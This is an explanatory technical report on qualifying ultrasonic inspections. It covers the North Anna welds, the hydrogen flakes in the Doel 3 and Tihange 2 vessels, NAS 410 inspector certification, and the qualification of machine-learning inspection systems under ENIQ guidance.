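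EPRI then required each plant to check its own entries within 60 days, and some plants might have had to re-examine welds early. The survey treated every site-specific mock-up as a reason for concern, whether or not EPRI had been involved, which was sensible because EPRI's involvement had not prevented the problem at North Anna. Contractors there installed overlays on all three hot-side nozzles.

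The response was less clear on whether an open trial should be enough for an unusual weld. In 2012 EPRI reviewed the North Anna justification again and still considered its open trial acceptable. Yet EPRI held that, under a new ASME rule for replacing inspection equipment, inspectors had to pass a blind test. Anderson and colleagues called this inconsistent and wanted the industry and the NRC to agree on one process. Their criticism seems right, because a new probe can change the result as much on an unusual weld as on a common one.

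Test pieces are still scarce. A later NRC programme tried to work around this with a "virtual flaw" method, which generates inspection data for people to analyse. *Results of a Virtual Round Robin Study to Estimate Probability of Detection* describes the method, which can produce many more examples than a workshop can build. But the method would not have revealed that too little sound was reaching the inner surface at North Anna unless the generated signals reproduced that loss.

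### Thousands of flakes in two Belgian vessels

The Belgian inspectors, by contrast, found far more than they were looking for. *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3* (2015), the final evaluation by Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), explains that the operator, Electrabel, inspected the Doel 3 vessel in June 2012 for cracks under the cladding. Such cracks had been found at the French plant Tricastin, where they had formed when the vessel was clad.

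Doel 3 had none, but the inspectors received several thousand echoes from inside the vessel steel, mostly in the two large forged rings around the reactor core. A second inspection in July, with probes that covered the full thickness of the wall, found more of them deeper in the wall. In September inspectors found similar flaws, though fewer, at Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design. Both reactors had been running for about 30 years.

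The flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, which are small internal cracks that form in a large steel forging when trapped hydrogen comes out of solution as the steel cools. They lie nearly parallel to the surface of the wall, so a beam sent straight into the steel reflects well from them. This orientation also makes them less dangerous than upright cracks, because the pressure in the vessel mainly stretches the wall along its surface and does little to pull the faces of a flake apart.

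Electrabel kept both reactors shut while it prepared a safety case for each. Electrabel (2013) argued that the flakes did not affect the structural integrity of either vessel, even in an accident. This conclusion depended on the inspection, because engineers need to know the flakes' size and orientation to calculate whether any could grow into a break.

In January 2013 FANC accepted that the flakes were real but was not sure that the inspection had found or measured all of them properly. It was particularly concerned about flaws that were small, tilted, hidden behind others, or close to the cladding, and it set conditions. By May, further tests and simulations had satisfied FANC that the inspection could find and characterise tilted and hidden flaws large enough to be critical. It therefore allowed both reactors to restart, which they did in June, but Electrabel still had to fully qualify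 the inspection before the next refuelling.

So for some months the two reactors ran on the basis of an inspection that nobody had fully qualified for these flaws. FANC had evidence that the critical flaws were detectable, but much of it came from simulation, and the trials on real flakes had not yet been done.

### A rejected shell as a test piece

Real hydrogen flakes are hard to obtain because manufacturers try to avoid them and have no reason to keep a forging that contains them. Only one suitable component was available, a shell called VB-395 from a rejected steam generator made by the French company Areva. It was an imperfect substitute because, as FANC noted in January 2013, it had no cladding and had not gone through the same heat treatment as the vessels.

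Electrabel's team inspected a piece of the shell, cut open about 100 flakes and compared their real sizes with the ultrasonic measurements. It also used simulations to estimate the effect of features such as the flakes' uneven, faceted surfaces. This combination of measurements and simulations was close to ENIQ's approach. The qualification had to cover flakes tilted by up to 16 degrees, more than the greatest tilt Electrabel predicted in the vessels.

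The results in February 2014 showed that the 2012 procedure had understated the size of a significant number of flakes. The software had marked the edge of each flake where the echo fell to half its peak, so on an uneven flake it could leave out parts that reflected much less sound than others. Electrabel changed the method to follow the echo across the whole flake.

The trials also showed that the old procedure could not detect flakes tilted by 16 degrees with the required confidence, especially at the far end of each probe's depth range. The new detection curves were for flakes 6 mm across, so they did not directly contradict FANC's 2013 conclusion, which concerned only flaws of critical size. But the undersizing undermined the earlier confidence that the inspection could characterise the flaws correctly.

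After Electrabel lowered the reporting threshold and used a more sensitive probe for the shallowest depths, the 2014 inspection reported about 60% more flaws than the 2012 inspection. The published counts rose from 8,062 to 13,047 at Doel 3 and from 2,011 to 3,149 at Tihange 2. The reported sizes also rose, partly because the new method was deliberately conservative and partly because it merged some neighbouring flakes into one.

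A hundred flakes is a large sample for reactor inspection. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting 100 out of 100 independent flaws would support a detection rate of at least 97%. But these flakes all came from one shell, VB-395, and cutting up more of it would not have shown whether flakes in the Belgian forgings had rougher surfaces or were clustered differently.

### Why the regulator allowed a second restart

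In March 2014, tests showed that radiation made VB-395's steel more brittle than expected. Cracks spread more easily in brittle steel, so Electrabel shut both reactors that month, earlier than planned.

According to the *Safety Evaluation Report* (2013) by Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, Electrabel had considered the VB-395 shell representative of the damage in the two vessels. By 2015 FANC regarded it as an outlier whose behaviour the vessels were unlikely to share. Deciding that a specimen is unrepresentative after it gives a bad result is grounds for suspicion, but Electrabel still had to include the extra effect seen in VB-395 in its formulas for predicting brittleness.

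The International Review Board (2015), a panel of outside specialists that the Belgian authorities had assembled to assess the unexpected brittleness, at first found Electrabel's studies "not yet mature enough" and asked for more information. FANC accepted the general method in July 2015 and authorised the restart in November.

Its reasoning began with the newly qualified inspection. A cautious calculation showed that more than 99.75% of the flaw configurations were harmless, and Electrabel analysed the rest in more detail. FANC also commissioned an evaluation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which made its own calculations with different software and found ample margin (*ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*).

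This was a strong check on the calculations but not on the measurements behind them, because FANC had excluded the qualification of the inspection from Oak Ridge's task. The check on the measurements relied on Bel V and on AIB-Vinçotte, the authorised inspection agency. Among other things, they checked that no cracks connected flakes at different depths in the wall. A straight beam cannot detect such connections, so the analysts used data from eight probes angled at 45 degrees and found no significant ones.

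FANC became more cautious in at least one respect. In 2013 it had accepted that a small number of imperfections at the edge of the cladding in Tihange 2 were not flakes. After long discussions with the authorities, Electrabel treated such imperfections as flakes in its 2015 calculations.

### Could the flakes be growing?

The most serious objection was that the flakes might be growing while the reactors ran. Professors Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that hydrogen from the cooling water could enter the steel, collect as gas inside the flakes and force them wider.

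FANC put the question to four Belgian academics unconnected to Electrabel or to either professor. They held hearings with both sides and consulted three other specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. FANC then ruled out this kind of growth. In a separate report on the hypothesis, FANC (2015) recalled an argument it had accepted two years earlier, that growth requires enough stress as well as enough hydrogen, and that the stress across a flake lying nearly flat is low during operation.

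FANC also pointed out that the 2012 and 2014 data showed no evidence of growth when analysts applied the same settings and thresholds to both. This is the right comparison, since a lower threshold increases the number of indications even if the steel hasn't changed. But the reactors had run for only about nine months between the two inspections, and slow growth over decades could have been too small to detect in that time. The argument against such growth therefore rested more on physics than on the repeated measurements.

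Other critics questioned the origin of the flaws. Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (January 2016), Ilse Tweer's commentary on FANC's report, treats it as the owner's claim that the flaws came from manufacture and had not grown. The owner itself had said only that they were "most likely" hydrogen flakes. Nobody can cut flakes out of a vessel that is still in use, so the evidence for their origin is indirect and the doubt is difficult to remove completely. But flakes that still look like manufacturing flaws after 30 years are at least some reason to think that they have not changed much.

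FANC required another inspection after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that these follow-up inspections again found additional flaws at both reactors. The operator concluded that no new flakes had appeared. It attributed some of the additional flaws to changes in the inspection conditions and found signals from the others in earlier recordings. That explanation is plausible, but a flaw population is hard to monitor while the instrument keeps improving. Unless inspectors keep at least one set of settings unchanged, they cannot separate a change in the steel from a change in the inspection.

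### The limits of the flaw list

The 2012 inspection at Doel 3 checked for cracks under the cladding, as Electrabel had asked. Even a perfect technical justification for that task would not have covered how accurately the procedure could size a flake. Flakes were not in what ENIQ calls the input information, so nobody would have calculated their echoes, chosen the most difficult ones or put them in a test piece. The inspectors noticed them because flakes happen to reflect a straight beam well. An equally unexpected flaw that reflected little sound could have gone undetected, and the vessel would still have passed.

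A blind test would not have helped, because its organisers also choose flaws from a list. North Anna had a similar problem, except that the blind tests left out a weld shape rather than a type of flaw. Dominion knew in advance that the test set lacked the taper and commissioned a justification to cover it, so a more demanding reviewer could have stopped the inspection or asked for a better trial. At Doel, a reviewer would have had to think of hydrogen flakes before raising a similar objection.

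Operators can extend the list with flaws that have appeared at other plants, as Electrabel did after Tricastin. They can also record the raw signals, including those that seem irrelevant at the time. North Anna's inspectors had left almost nothing to reanalyse, but Electrabel had kept its 2012 data and could analyse them again once it knew that the sizing method was wrong.

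## NAS 410: certifying inspectors by training, experience and examination

The blind tests that North Anna's inspectors had passed covered a particular procedure and class of weld. Aerospace certification is much broader and covers an inspector for a whole method, such as ultrasound or radiography. Its main standard, NAS 410, sets minimum requirements for inspectors' training, experience, eyesight and examinations. It doesn't qualify the procedures they follow, require a technical justification or measure anyone's probability of detection.

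Aerospace companies measure detection rates separately from certifying inspectors. Bertenshaw's *Report from the Aerospace Workshop on Technique Validation and Standards* summarises a British meeting in October 2022, where Martin Wall of ESR Technology traced probability of detection to American aerospace in 1972. The usual requirement is to establish the flaw size that an inspection finds 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, normally through blind trials. That figure describes the inspection technique, and a NAS 410 certificate does not show whether its holder can match it.

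The Aerospace Industries Association replaced Revision 5 of NAS 410 (2020) with Revision 6 in December 2025. The current edition of the matching European standard, EN 4179 (CEN's *Aerospace series*, 2026), followed in February 2026. The main changes concern the most senior inspectors, who now must pass an additional basic examination and can earn credits towards their first certificate. The hours below come from organisations that apply Revision 5. Training and experience hours for junior inspectors aren't on CEN's list of significant changes, so they have probably stayed the same.

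### The levels

| Level | Permitted work | Training in ultrasound | Experience in ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Practises under observation and cannot accept or reject parts | None yet | None yet |
| Level 1 | Sets up equipment and inspects parts under written instructions, but judges the results only in approved cases | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Level 2 | Inspects parts, interprets the signals and accepts or rejects the parts | 80 hours in total | 800 hours in total |
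| Level 3 | Chooses methods, approves procedures, and trains and examines others | As for Level 2 | 1 to 4 further years, depending on education |

Level 1 also has a restricted form for a narrow range of work. One Level 3, called the responsible Level 3, runs the employer's certification programme and issues the certificates.

### One ultrasonic candidate

A new employee of an aircraft repair company who wants to go straight to Level 2 in ultrasound needs 80 hours of formal training. The Japan National Aerospace NDT Board's *Qualification Standard* (2017, revised 2023) and the Air Force Sustainment Center's *Qualification of Nondestructive Inspection Personnel* (2024) both give this figure. The training covers how flaws form, how the equipment works, and what each technique can and cannot do.

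She also needs 800 hours of experience. The Air Force center counts at most 80% of a shift, or 6.4 hours of an eight-hour day, so this would take her at least 125 working days, or about six months. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's guide to the 2026 rules, *Guidance Material for Non-Destructive Testing (NDT) Qualification* (2026), calls for at least 30% of the experience, here 240 hours, to come from inspection tasks in the real workplace. The rest can include setting up equipment and practising on test samples. The rules set a minimum number of hours but not of flaws, so she could finish having seen very few real cracks.

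An inspector must pass a vision test before she can be certified. One option is to read the very small Jaeger No. 1 print from at least 30 cm with one eye, with glasses if necessary. She repeats this test every year and takes a colour test every five years.

Three examinations follow:

- The general examination has at least 40 questions on the theory of ultrasound. It is closed-book, and she needs 70%, or 28 correct answers out of 40.
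- The specific examination has at least 30 questions on the equipment, procedures and specifications that her employer uses. It is open-book, and she needs 70% again, or 21 out of 30.
- In the practical examination, she inspects at least two unfamiliar test samples, with at least one for each technique on her certificate. She needs 70% and must find every flaw that the examiner requires.

The Japanese board lists two ultrasonic techniques: contact testing, in which the probe touches the part, and immersion testing, in which water carries the sound between the probe and the part. To certify in both, a candidate could inspect one sample with each technique.

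A candidate must also average at least 80% over the three examinations, so scoring 70% on each is a fail. A candidate who scores 75% on the general examination and 72% on the specific one needs at least 93% on the practical. In the practical, the examiner marks how the candidate sets up the equipment, follows the instructions, interprets the signals and records the results.

The Air Force center also limits false calls, usually to about 10% of the areas inspected. In its example of a sample with 14 bolt holes, the center rounds 1.4 up to two allowed false calls. A candidate who makes a third fails, regardless of her other marks.

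### Keeping the certificate

If she passes, the responsible Level 3 certifies her for five years on the employer's behalf. A Level 3 then watches her work and reviews her proficiency every 12 months. According to the Thai guidance, the employer suspends the certificate if her vision test or annual review lapses, if her work is unsatisfactory, or if she doesn't use the method for 12 consecutive months. After 24 months without using the method, she loses the certificate and has to requalify.

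To renew certification after five years, an inspector retakes the specific and practical examinations but not the general one. ENIQ's personnel certificates also expire, but NAS 410 adds an annual review, which could catch bad habits years before the next examination. How much the review catches depends on whether the Level 3 happens to see the inspector working on a flawed part.

### What two test samples can show

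The rules set a minimum number of samples, but a sample can contain as few as one flaw. If the candidate's two samples have one flaw each, she passes the detection part by finding both. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that her detection rate is at least 22%. If she used a different technique on each sample, she found only one flaw with each, which shows only that her detection rate with that technique is at least 5%.

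The next table gives the chance that a candidate finds every flaw, assuming that the flaws are independent and equally difficult.

| True detection rate | Chance of finding 2 out of 2 | Chance of finding 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

A candidate who finds only half of such flaws has a one-in-four chance of passing the detection part. She can try again after more training, with different samples. If the training didn't help, her chance of passing at least once in two attempts would be 44%.

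Because a single miss is a fail, a test with ten flaws would fail nearly all the weak candidates, but also about two-thirds of those who find 90% of flaws. An examiner who wants competent people to pass therefore has to choose flaws that they would almost never miss. A pass is then good evidence that someone can find clear flaws, but poor evidence that they can find faint ones.

The limit on false calls is not very strict either. If one of the 14 bolt holes is cracked, someone who picks three holes at random has a 21% chance of including the cracked one, and would then make only two false calls. The chance of doing this on both of two such samples is about 5%.

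However, the practical examination provides more than a count of hits and misses. An examiner who sees a candidate calibrate the instrument badly or skip some of the scan learns something that would apply to many other parts. The written papers add evidence that the candidate understands what she is doing. This evidence cannot be converted into a detection rate, but it is a reasonable way to judge whether someone is ready to work under a good procedure.

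### The Level 3's judgement

NAS 410 includes physical reasoning in the training and the general examination. A Level 2 inspector who knows why a tilted crack gives a weak echo may notice that an instruction is unsuitable for a part. However, the Level 3 decides whether to use that instruction and is responsible for its technical adequacy.

Level 3 candidates show they can do this by writing an inspection procedure. The examiner marks it for technical accuracy, content and clarity, and the pass mark is again 70%. The Thai guidance doesn't ask for a trial of the procedure on flawed specimens. The Air Force center goes further by requiring that these procedures be validated and that candidates show they can use the equipment.

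A good Level 3 may consider the same physics as the writer of a technical justification, including the beam angle, the flaw hardest to detect and the margin above the noise. But NAS 410 doesn't require the Level 3 to write this reasoning down and send it to an independent body. If the Level 3 overlooks a parameter, there may be no document from which anyone else could spot the omission.

The repair company's Level 3 is not solely responsible for an aircraft inspection. Under the Thai guidance, the Level 3 may not depart from an inspection that the approved maintenance data prescribe. The manufacturer may already have measured how well that inspection works. The Level 3's judgement matters more when the manufacturer gives only general information and the repair company has to write its own detailed instructions.

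Most safeguards on independence concern the examinations. In Thailand, an outside agency must examine the responsible Level 3. Nobody may take an examination from a subordinate, and two examiners may not examine each other. The employer locks away the examination samples and never gives a candidate the same one twice. These rules make it harder to get a certificate dishonestly, but they don't provide an independent check on whether an inspection procedure works.

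New methods pose another problem because nobody can act as examiner at first. At the 2022 workshop, Tim Barden of Rolls-Royce described how the company introduced flash thermography, which uses a burst of heat and an infrared camera to reveal flaws under a surface. Britain had no Level 3 in the method, so its national aerospace testing board had to devise a process for creating the first, or "genesis", Level 3.

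The Air Force center has its own minimum for such cases, which for someone without a technical education is 80 hours of study, 300 hours of experience, and either a Level 3 certificate or two Level 2 certificates in other methods. This is a sensible way to start, but the first expert's knowledge of the new method is tested less than that of later candidates.

### Differences between certified inspectors

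Evidence from industrial ultrasound shows that certified inspectors can get different results on the same flaws, so certification does not guarantee equal ability. In the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI), a series of trials sponsored by the British Health and Safety Executive from the late 1990s, certified inspectors used manual ultrasound on test pieces typical of industrial plant, and their performance varied widely. The third round of PANI examined human factors that might help to explain the variation.

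The nuclear round robins also found large differences between teams, but PANI is more relevant to certification because its inspectors did the kind of manual work their certificates covered.

A short examination would produce this pattern even if every examiner were honest and careful. Suppose half the candidates would find 95% of the flaws in service and the other half would find 65%. If the examination has two flaws, each as hard to find as those in service, about 90% of the first group and 42% of the second would find both and pass. Nearly a third of those who passed would come from the weaker group. The examination would raise the average detection rate from 80% among all candidates to about 85% among those who passed, which is worthwhile, but an operator still could not tell which group a certified inspector came from.

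These trials are limited evidence about NAS 410. They used pressure vessels, pipes and similar components, and an aircraft inspector who checks the same kind of part every week may be more consistent. They also compared only certified inspectors, so they can't show how much worse people without certificates would do. The trials are a good reason not to treat a certificate as a measured detection rate, but they don't justify abolishing certification.

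### ISO 9712 and ENIQ's job-specific tests

Outside aerospace, many inspectors hold certificates under the international standard ISO 9712. These certificates are also specific to a method and level, but an independent certification body issues them instead of the employer. ENIQ's Recommended Practice 10 covers qualifying people for a particular nuclear inspection.

At the 2022 workshop, Greg Garrett of the Inspection Validation Centre, then part of the engineering company Jacobs, described how this works in Britain. Inspectors train on the qualified procedure, then take written, oral and practical examinations in applying it. The centre also tests the procedure itself on a blind test piece with worst-case defects, although ENIQ generally prefers open trials for procedures.

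| | NAS 410 and EN 4179 | ISO 9712 | ENIQ personnel qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The employer | An independent certification body | The qualification body |
| What it covers | A method and the employer's techniques | A method, usually within an industrial sector | A particular inspection |
| Practical test | Samples typical of the employer's work | Samples typical of the sector | Test pieces chosen for that inspection |
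| After a change of employer | The certificate ends | The certificate still stands, but the new employer must authorise the work | Depends on whether the new job uses the same qualified inspection |

The Thai guidance lets an aerospace employer accept a current ISO 9712 certificate in place of the general examination, for which the candidate then receives a score of 80%. The certificate therefore counts as evidence that the candidate understands ultrasound. The candidate must still take the specific and practical examinations, which test whether they can inspect the company's own kind of part.

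An inspector's certificate does not transfer even between two NAS 410 employers. The inspector takes the training records to the new job, and the new employer can give credit for earlier training, experience and the general examination. The new employer still has to provide refresher training and set new specific and practical examinations.

### When a broad certificate is enough

The case for broad certification is mostly practical. If a company has 20 inspectors and 50 inspection procedures, testing every inspector on every procedure would take 1,000 tests. Many of an inspector's skills, such as calibrating an instrument, keeping the probe in good contact and recognising a false echo, also carry over from one part to another. For routine inspections with strong signals, it makes sense to test these skills once, on a few typical samples, and to check them every year. Certification also excludes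 people who have had no training or can't see the screen properly.

These arguments are much weaker for a difficult inspection, which may depend on a skill that the typical samples didn't test. The Air Force center allows for this in its own rules, which require task-specific training if an inspection is complex or critical enough and bar Level 1 inspectors from flight-critical components even when a manager would otherwise grant a waiver.

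Participants at the 2022 workshop thought that even an inspection any competent Level 2 should manage may need its own practical examination, particularly in industries that bring in temporary inspectors during shutdowns. For narrow jobs, one participant suggested a very limited certificate that would take fewer than the usual 800 hours. Both ideas would bring aerospace practice closer to ENIQ's, because they base the evidence on the specific task.

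The workshop also raised doubts about how well the certification schemes prepare a Level 3 to validate an inspection. Tom Barber of BAE Systems described replacing radiography with ultrasound for welds in naval pipes. His team had no established approval process to follow, so it broadly adopted ENIQ's. He said that some Level 3s may find the published validation methods hard to interpret unless they have worked with them, and the presentation suggested adding general training in validation to all the certification schemes. This seems sensible because NAS 410 leaves so much to the Level 3. Bertenshaw concluded that aerospace had no up-to-date guidance on qualifying a technique, whereas the nuclear industry had ENIQ's reports.

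For a difficult inspection, an employer would do best to treat the NAS 410 certificate as an entry requirement and test the inspector on realistic flaws in the actual part. It would still have to qualify the procedure separately, because even a well-trained inspector can't detect a flaw that returns no echo. At North Anna, for example, the probe may have sent too little sound to the inner surface of the weld.

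## Qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning

In the inspections described so far, a person decides whether an ultrasonic signal comes from a flaw. Neural networks can now do part of that job. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give it recordings they have labelled as flawed or clean, and a training algorithm changes the weights until the program's answers match the labels.

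This leaves a gap in the technical justification. In the earlier pipe example, inspectors reported any echo above 20% DAC, so an engineer could calculate the echo from an untested crack and check whether it exceeded the cut-off. A network has no written cut-off, so although the engineer can still calculate the echo, they can't tell from the weights whether the network will flag it.

Procedures don't fully describe human judgement either, but inspectors know something about cracks in general. *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2021) points out that inspectors often train on drilled holes and machined notches and still find real cracks, because they can reason about how the signals will differ. A network can't reason this way, so its training data must contain the variation it will encounter.

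### What ENIQ asks for

ENIQ first addressed the qualification of machine learning systems in a 2020 position paper, Report 64, and then in Recommended Practice 13, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). SNETP still lists the first issue of the recommended practice. Recommended Practice 13 keeps the usual framework of input information, a technical justification and practical trials, and it covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning.

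The first step is to decide what the network will do. ENIQ describes four uses:

- A person analyses all the data, and the network independently checks the result.
- A person analyses all the data, with alerts from the network.
- The network screens the data, and a person looks only at what it flags.
- The network does the whole analysis.

ENIQ concludes that all four uses need qualification. The first needs it because the network's results may influence an analyst who knows them. EPRI (2025) instead says that a utility can use such a tool for backup oversight without qualifying it. This seems reasonable if the qualified analysts record their own results before they see the network's. The third use needs particularly good evidence on detection, because nobody looks at the data that the network doesn't flag.

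The justification then follows the standard layout, with these additions:

| Part of the justification | What ENIQ expects for the network |
|---|---|
| Overview | Its role, the reason for using it, the chosen algorithm and the expected results |
| Influential parameters | How the algorithm might fail, the datasets and the software version, but not a defence of every internal parameter |
| Physical reasoning | Mainly a defence of any simulated or altered training signals |
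| Experimental evidence | Suitable performance statistics, their uncertainty, and results on unseen data |
| Parametric studies | Further checks that simulated or altered signals are realistic |
| Equipment and data analysis | How the vendor commissioned the software and controls its versions |

The training data must cover the inspection described in the input information, include enough representative flaws and harmless signals, and be free of bias that could harm the results. ENIQ sets no minimum number of examples but asks developers to show how performance changes as they add data, which indicates whether they have enough. They can also estimate the uncertainty by training several versions of the network on different parts of the data and measuring how much the results vary.

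Developers need three separate datasets. They train the network on the first and monitor its progress on the second. The qualification body designs and controls the third, and uses it only for qualification. The second set can't be used for qualification because a developer who tries 50 versions of the network and keeps the one that scores best on that set has partly fitted the network to it. This is a form of overfitting, in which a network does well on the data used in its development but poorly on new flaws.

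For the practical trials, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial instead of the usual open trial of the procedure and blind trial of the inspectors. The qualification body might require the system to find every flaw at or above the target size, and can add smaller flaws to see how much margin it has. The test should include flaws that are physically hard to detect, as usual, and possibly types that were rare in the training data. A type of crack that returns a strong echo could therefore be a worst case for the network if the training data contained few examples of it.

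Merging the trials may save some test pieces, although the network may need extra flaws. The qualification body also loses the explanations that inspectors give in an open trial. Koskinen and colleagues suggest partly replacing these with software that shows which parts of an image most affected the network's decision. The software could reveal that a network is responding to the wrong feature, but not how it will respond to a crack it hasn't been tested on.

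ENIQ also allows qualification without a new trial in some cases, for example if the same system has worked in similar settings and the vendor can show that the system's input data have not changed.

### Making thousands of images from a few cracks

Training a neural network may require thousands of labelled examples, but a qualification project may have only ten cracks. Developers make up the difference with data augmentation, creating altered copies of the data they have. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) used a version called virtual flaws in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*.

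The method starts with a scan of a specimen that contains a known crack. Software compares the cracked part of the scan, point by point, with a flawless part and extracts the difference, which is the signal from the crack. It can then insert that signal elsewhere along the weld, where the background noise is different, or into a scan of another specimen. It can also weaken the signal to imitate a smaller crack. The original signal is real, which is an advantage over a complete simulation.

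The insertion may leave traces, and a network could learn to detect those instead of cracks. Virkkunen and colleagues therefore also copied pieces of clean weld from one place to another, so that images without cracks went through the same process.

Weakening a signal is harder to justify. The researchers assumed that the strength of the echo matters most for detection, but on assembly 21 that strength depended on the crack's tilt as well as its size. An echo at half strength therefore doesn't correspond to any particular smaller crack size, and weakening the echo from an upright crack won't reproduce the echo from a tilted one.

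### Three cracks behind 20,000 images

Virkkunen and colleagues began with one weld in a stainless steel pipe, containing three thermal fatigue cracks 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. From a single scan line at one beam angle, they generated 20,000 variations for training and validation.

They then made 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, and gave them to the network and to three experienced inspectors from VTT. The network found all 86 cracks, the smallest of which was 0.9 mm. The inspectors did worse. The crack sizes they could each find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm.

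The network's 0.9 mm is the smallest crack it found, which makes it a slightly different kind of figure from the inspectors' results. The usual statistical method needs some misses to fit a curve, and the network had none, so the researchers added 30 imaginary misses of zero-size cracks to all the results before reporting that figure. The choice of inspectors also affected the comparison. In an earlier test with similar images, most people from an advanced inspection course achieved 1 to 2.5 mm, and the best achieved 1 mm.

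The 2019 preprint called the network's performance "superhuman". The abstract of the journal version, *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2021), claims only "human-level performance", which the evidence supports better. The inspectors used an online tool that the researchers did not consider realistic, and Trueflaw, the Finnish company that sells the virtual-flaw software, supplied the augmentation and the initial training.

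The larger problem is that the 86 images showed only three cracks. Finding 86 out of 86 independent cracks would support, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 96%, but finding three out of three supports only 37%. Even 37% is generous, because the network had trained on signals from the same three cracks. The test images differed only in where those signals appeared and how strong they were.

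The study shows that a network can recognise those three signals against many different parts of that weld, which is an achievement in a noisy material, but not that it would recognise a fourth crack. Virkkunen and colleagues call three flaws clearly insufficient, note that an American standard for measuring detection rates requires 30, and don't expect the network to work on more general tasks without further training.

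A larger set of cracks would also show how much detection varies between cracks of the same size, which copies of three cracks cannot show, however many are made. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) discusses a proposal to report the detection rate for the harder flaws of each size, instead of the average, when safety is at stake. For example, if a network always finds nine of ten cracks of a given size and never finds the other one, the average detection rate is 90%, but the rate for the hardest tenth is zero.

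### How a network can fail on new data

Koskinen and colleagues had a similar problem with the background. They had scanned only one weld, and each training image covered its full scanned length, so the network learned the pattern of that weld instead of learning to detect flaws. When they noticed this, they cropped the images to half their width at different positions so that the background varied. Testing on more images of the same weld could easily have missed the problem.

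Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) report a more complete failure in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*. In NRC-funded work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Oak Ridge, they trained networks on images of a steel plate with four saw cuts. On a pipe section with both saw cuts and fatigue cracks, a network flagged 262 of the 270 flawed images and none of the 327 clean ones. On another section, with three fatigue cracks, a network trained on the same plate flagged none of the 128 flawed images.

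It also flagged none of that pipe section's 352 clean images, so its overall accuracy was 73%. A network that finds no flaws can therefore still have a tolerable accuracy figure, which is a good reason for ENIQ to make vendors justify their choice of statistics.

The same result casts doubt on ENIQ's recommendation to watch the false-call rate as an early warning. ENIQ expects that a network given unfamiliar data will usually make more false calls before it starts to miss flaws, because there are far more clean places than flawed ones. A 2022 EPRI technical brief gives an example consistent with this. When most of the data came from an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data, the network flagged 13% of the data, more than in other plant tests, but still included every flawed region. The PNNL failure, however, involved no false calls, so while a sudden rise in flags is a good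 reason to stop and investigate, a low rate is weak evidence that the network is working.

More varied training data can help. In another PNNL experiment, researchers augmented the training data by shifting images, changing their strength and adding noise. They scored how well networks separated flawed from clean images, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 before augmentation and from 0.97 to 0.999 afterwards. However, the augmentation covered only kinds of variation that someone had anticipated.

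### Why retraining reopens the qualification

Retraining can also be useful, as EPRI found in a trial at an American plant in early 2022. The plant was inspecting 78 penetrations, where tubes pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. EPRI first ran a network on recordings from the previous inspection. The network flagged about 5% of the data, partly because of a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The developers retrained it on site with three of the plant's files and checked on benchmark data that it still detected flaws as well as before. The retrained network flagged about 2% of the data from the current inspection, and the analysts who reviewed those parts reached the same results as the plant's qualified vendor.

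In a qualified inspection, the model could not be changed without going back to the qualification body. ENIQ requires frozen software, and under EPRI's proposed qualification process, any change to the frozen model invalidates the qualification.

This is strict but sensible. If a vendor changes a probe angle from 45 to 48 degrees, an engineer can calculate the effect on each echo. But retraining may change every weight in the network, even if the developer adds only three files, and nobody can calculate which cracks will become harder to detect. Elen and colleagues tested a commercial system on welds joining dissimilar metals. An April 2025 version missed three flaws, and a version delivered in June found all of them but made more false calls. They had to repeat the test to learn how the update had changed detection.

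A new probe, a different sampling rate or a new way of scaling the recordings can matter even if the weights stay the same, because it changes what the network receives. The usual rule about sending changes back to the qualification body should therefore cover the software that prepares the data as well as the network.

The qualification body can store the recordings and rerun a test without making new specimens, but keeping the test blind is difficult. Suppose a version must find all ten flaws in a test to pass, and a vendor submits five versions that would each find 80% of flaws. Each version has an 11% chance of passing. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 43%. The qualification body can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, reporting only whether a version passed, and adding new flaws.

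ENIQ mentions another option for vendors who want to keep training on plant data. One frozen, qualified network does the inspections while a second one trains on the new recordings. Nobody uses the second network's results until it has been qualified as the next revision. ENIQ's guidance does not cover the details of continuous learning.

### Ringhals and what followed

Machine learning was first used in a qualified nuclear ultrasonic inspection in June 2025, at Ringhals in Sweden, according to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system for vessel head penetrations, Wesdyne was the inspection vendor, and the Swedish qualification body SQC issued the qualification. The network screens the recordings, and human analysts review what it highlights and make the final decisions.

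Trueflaw's announcement says that the system makes inspection faster and more reliable, but it includes no detection or false-call figures. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, repeats the announcement almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. Trueflaw and SQC each had someone among the eight people who drafted Recommended Practice 13. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes published test results more important.

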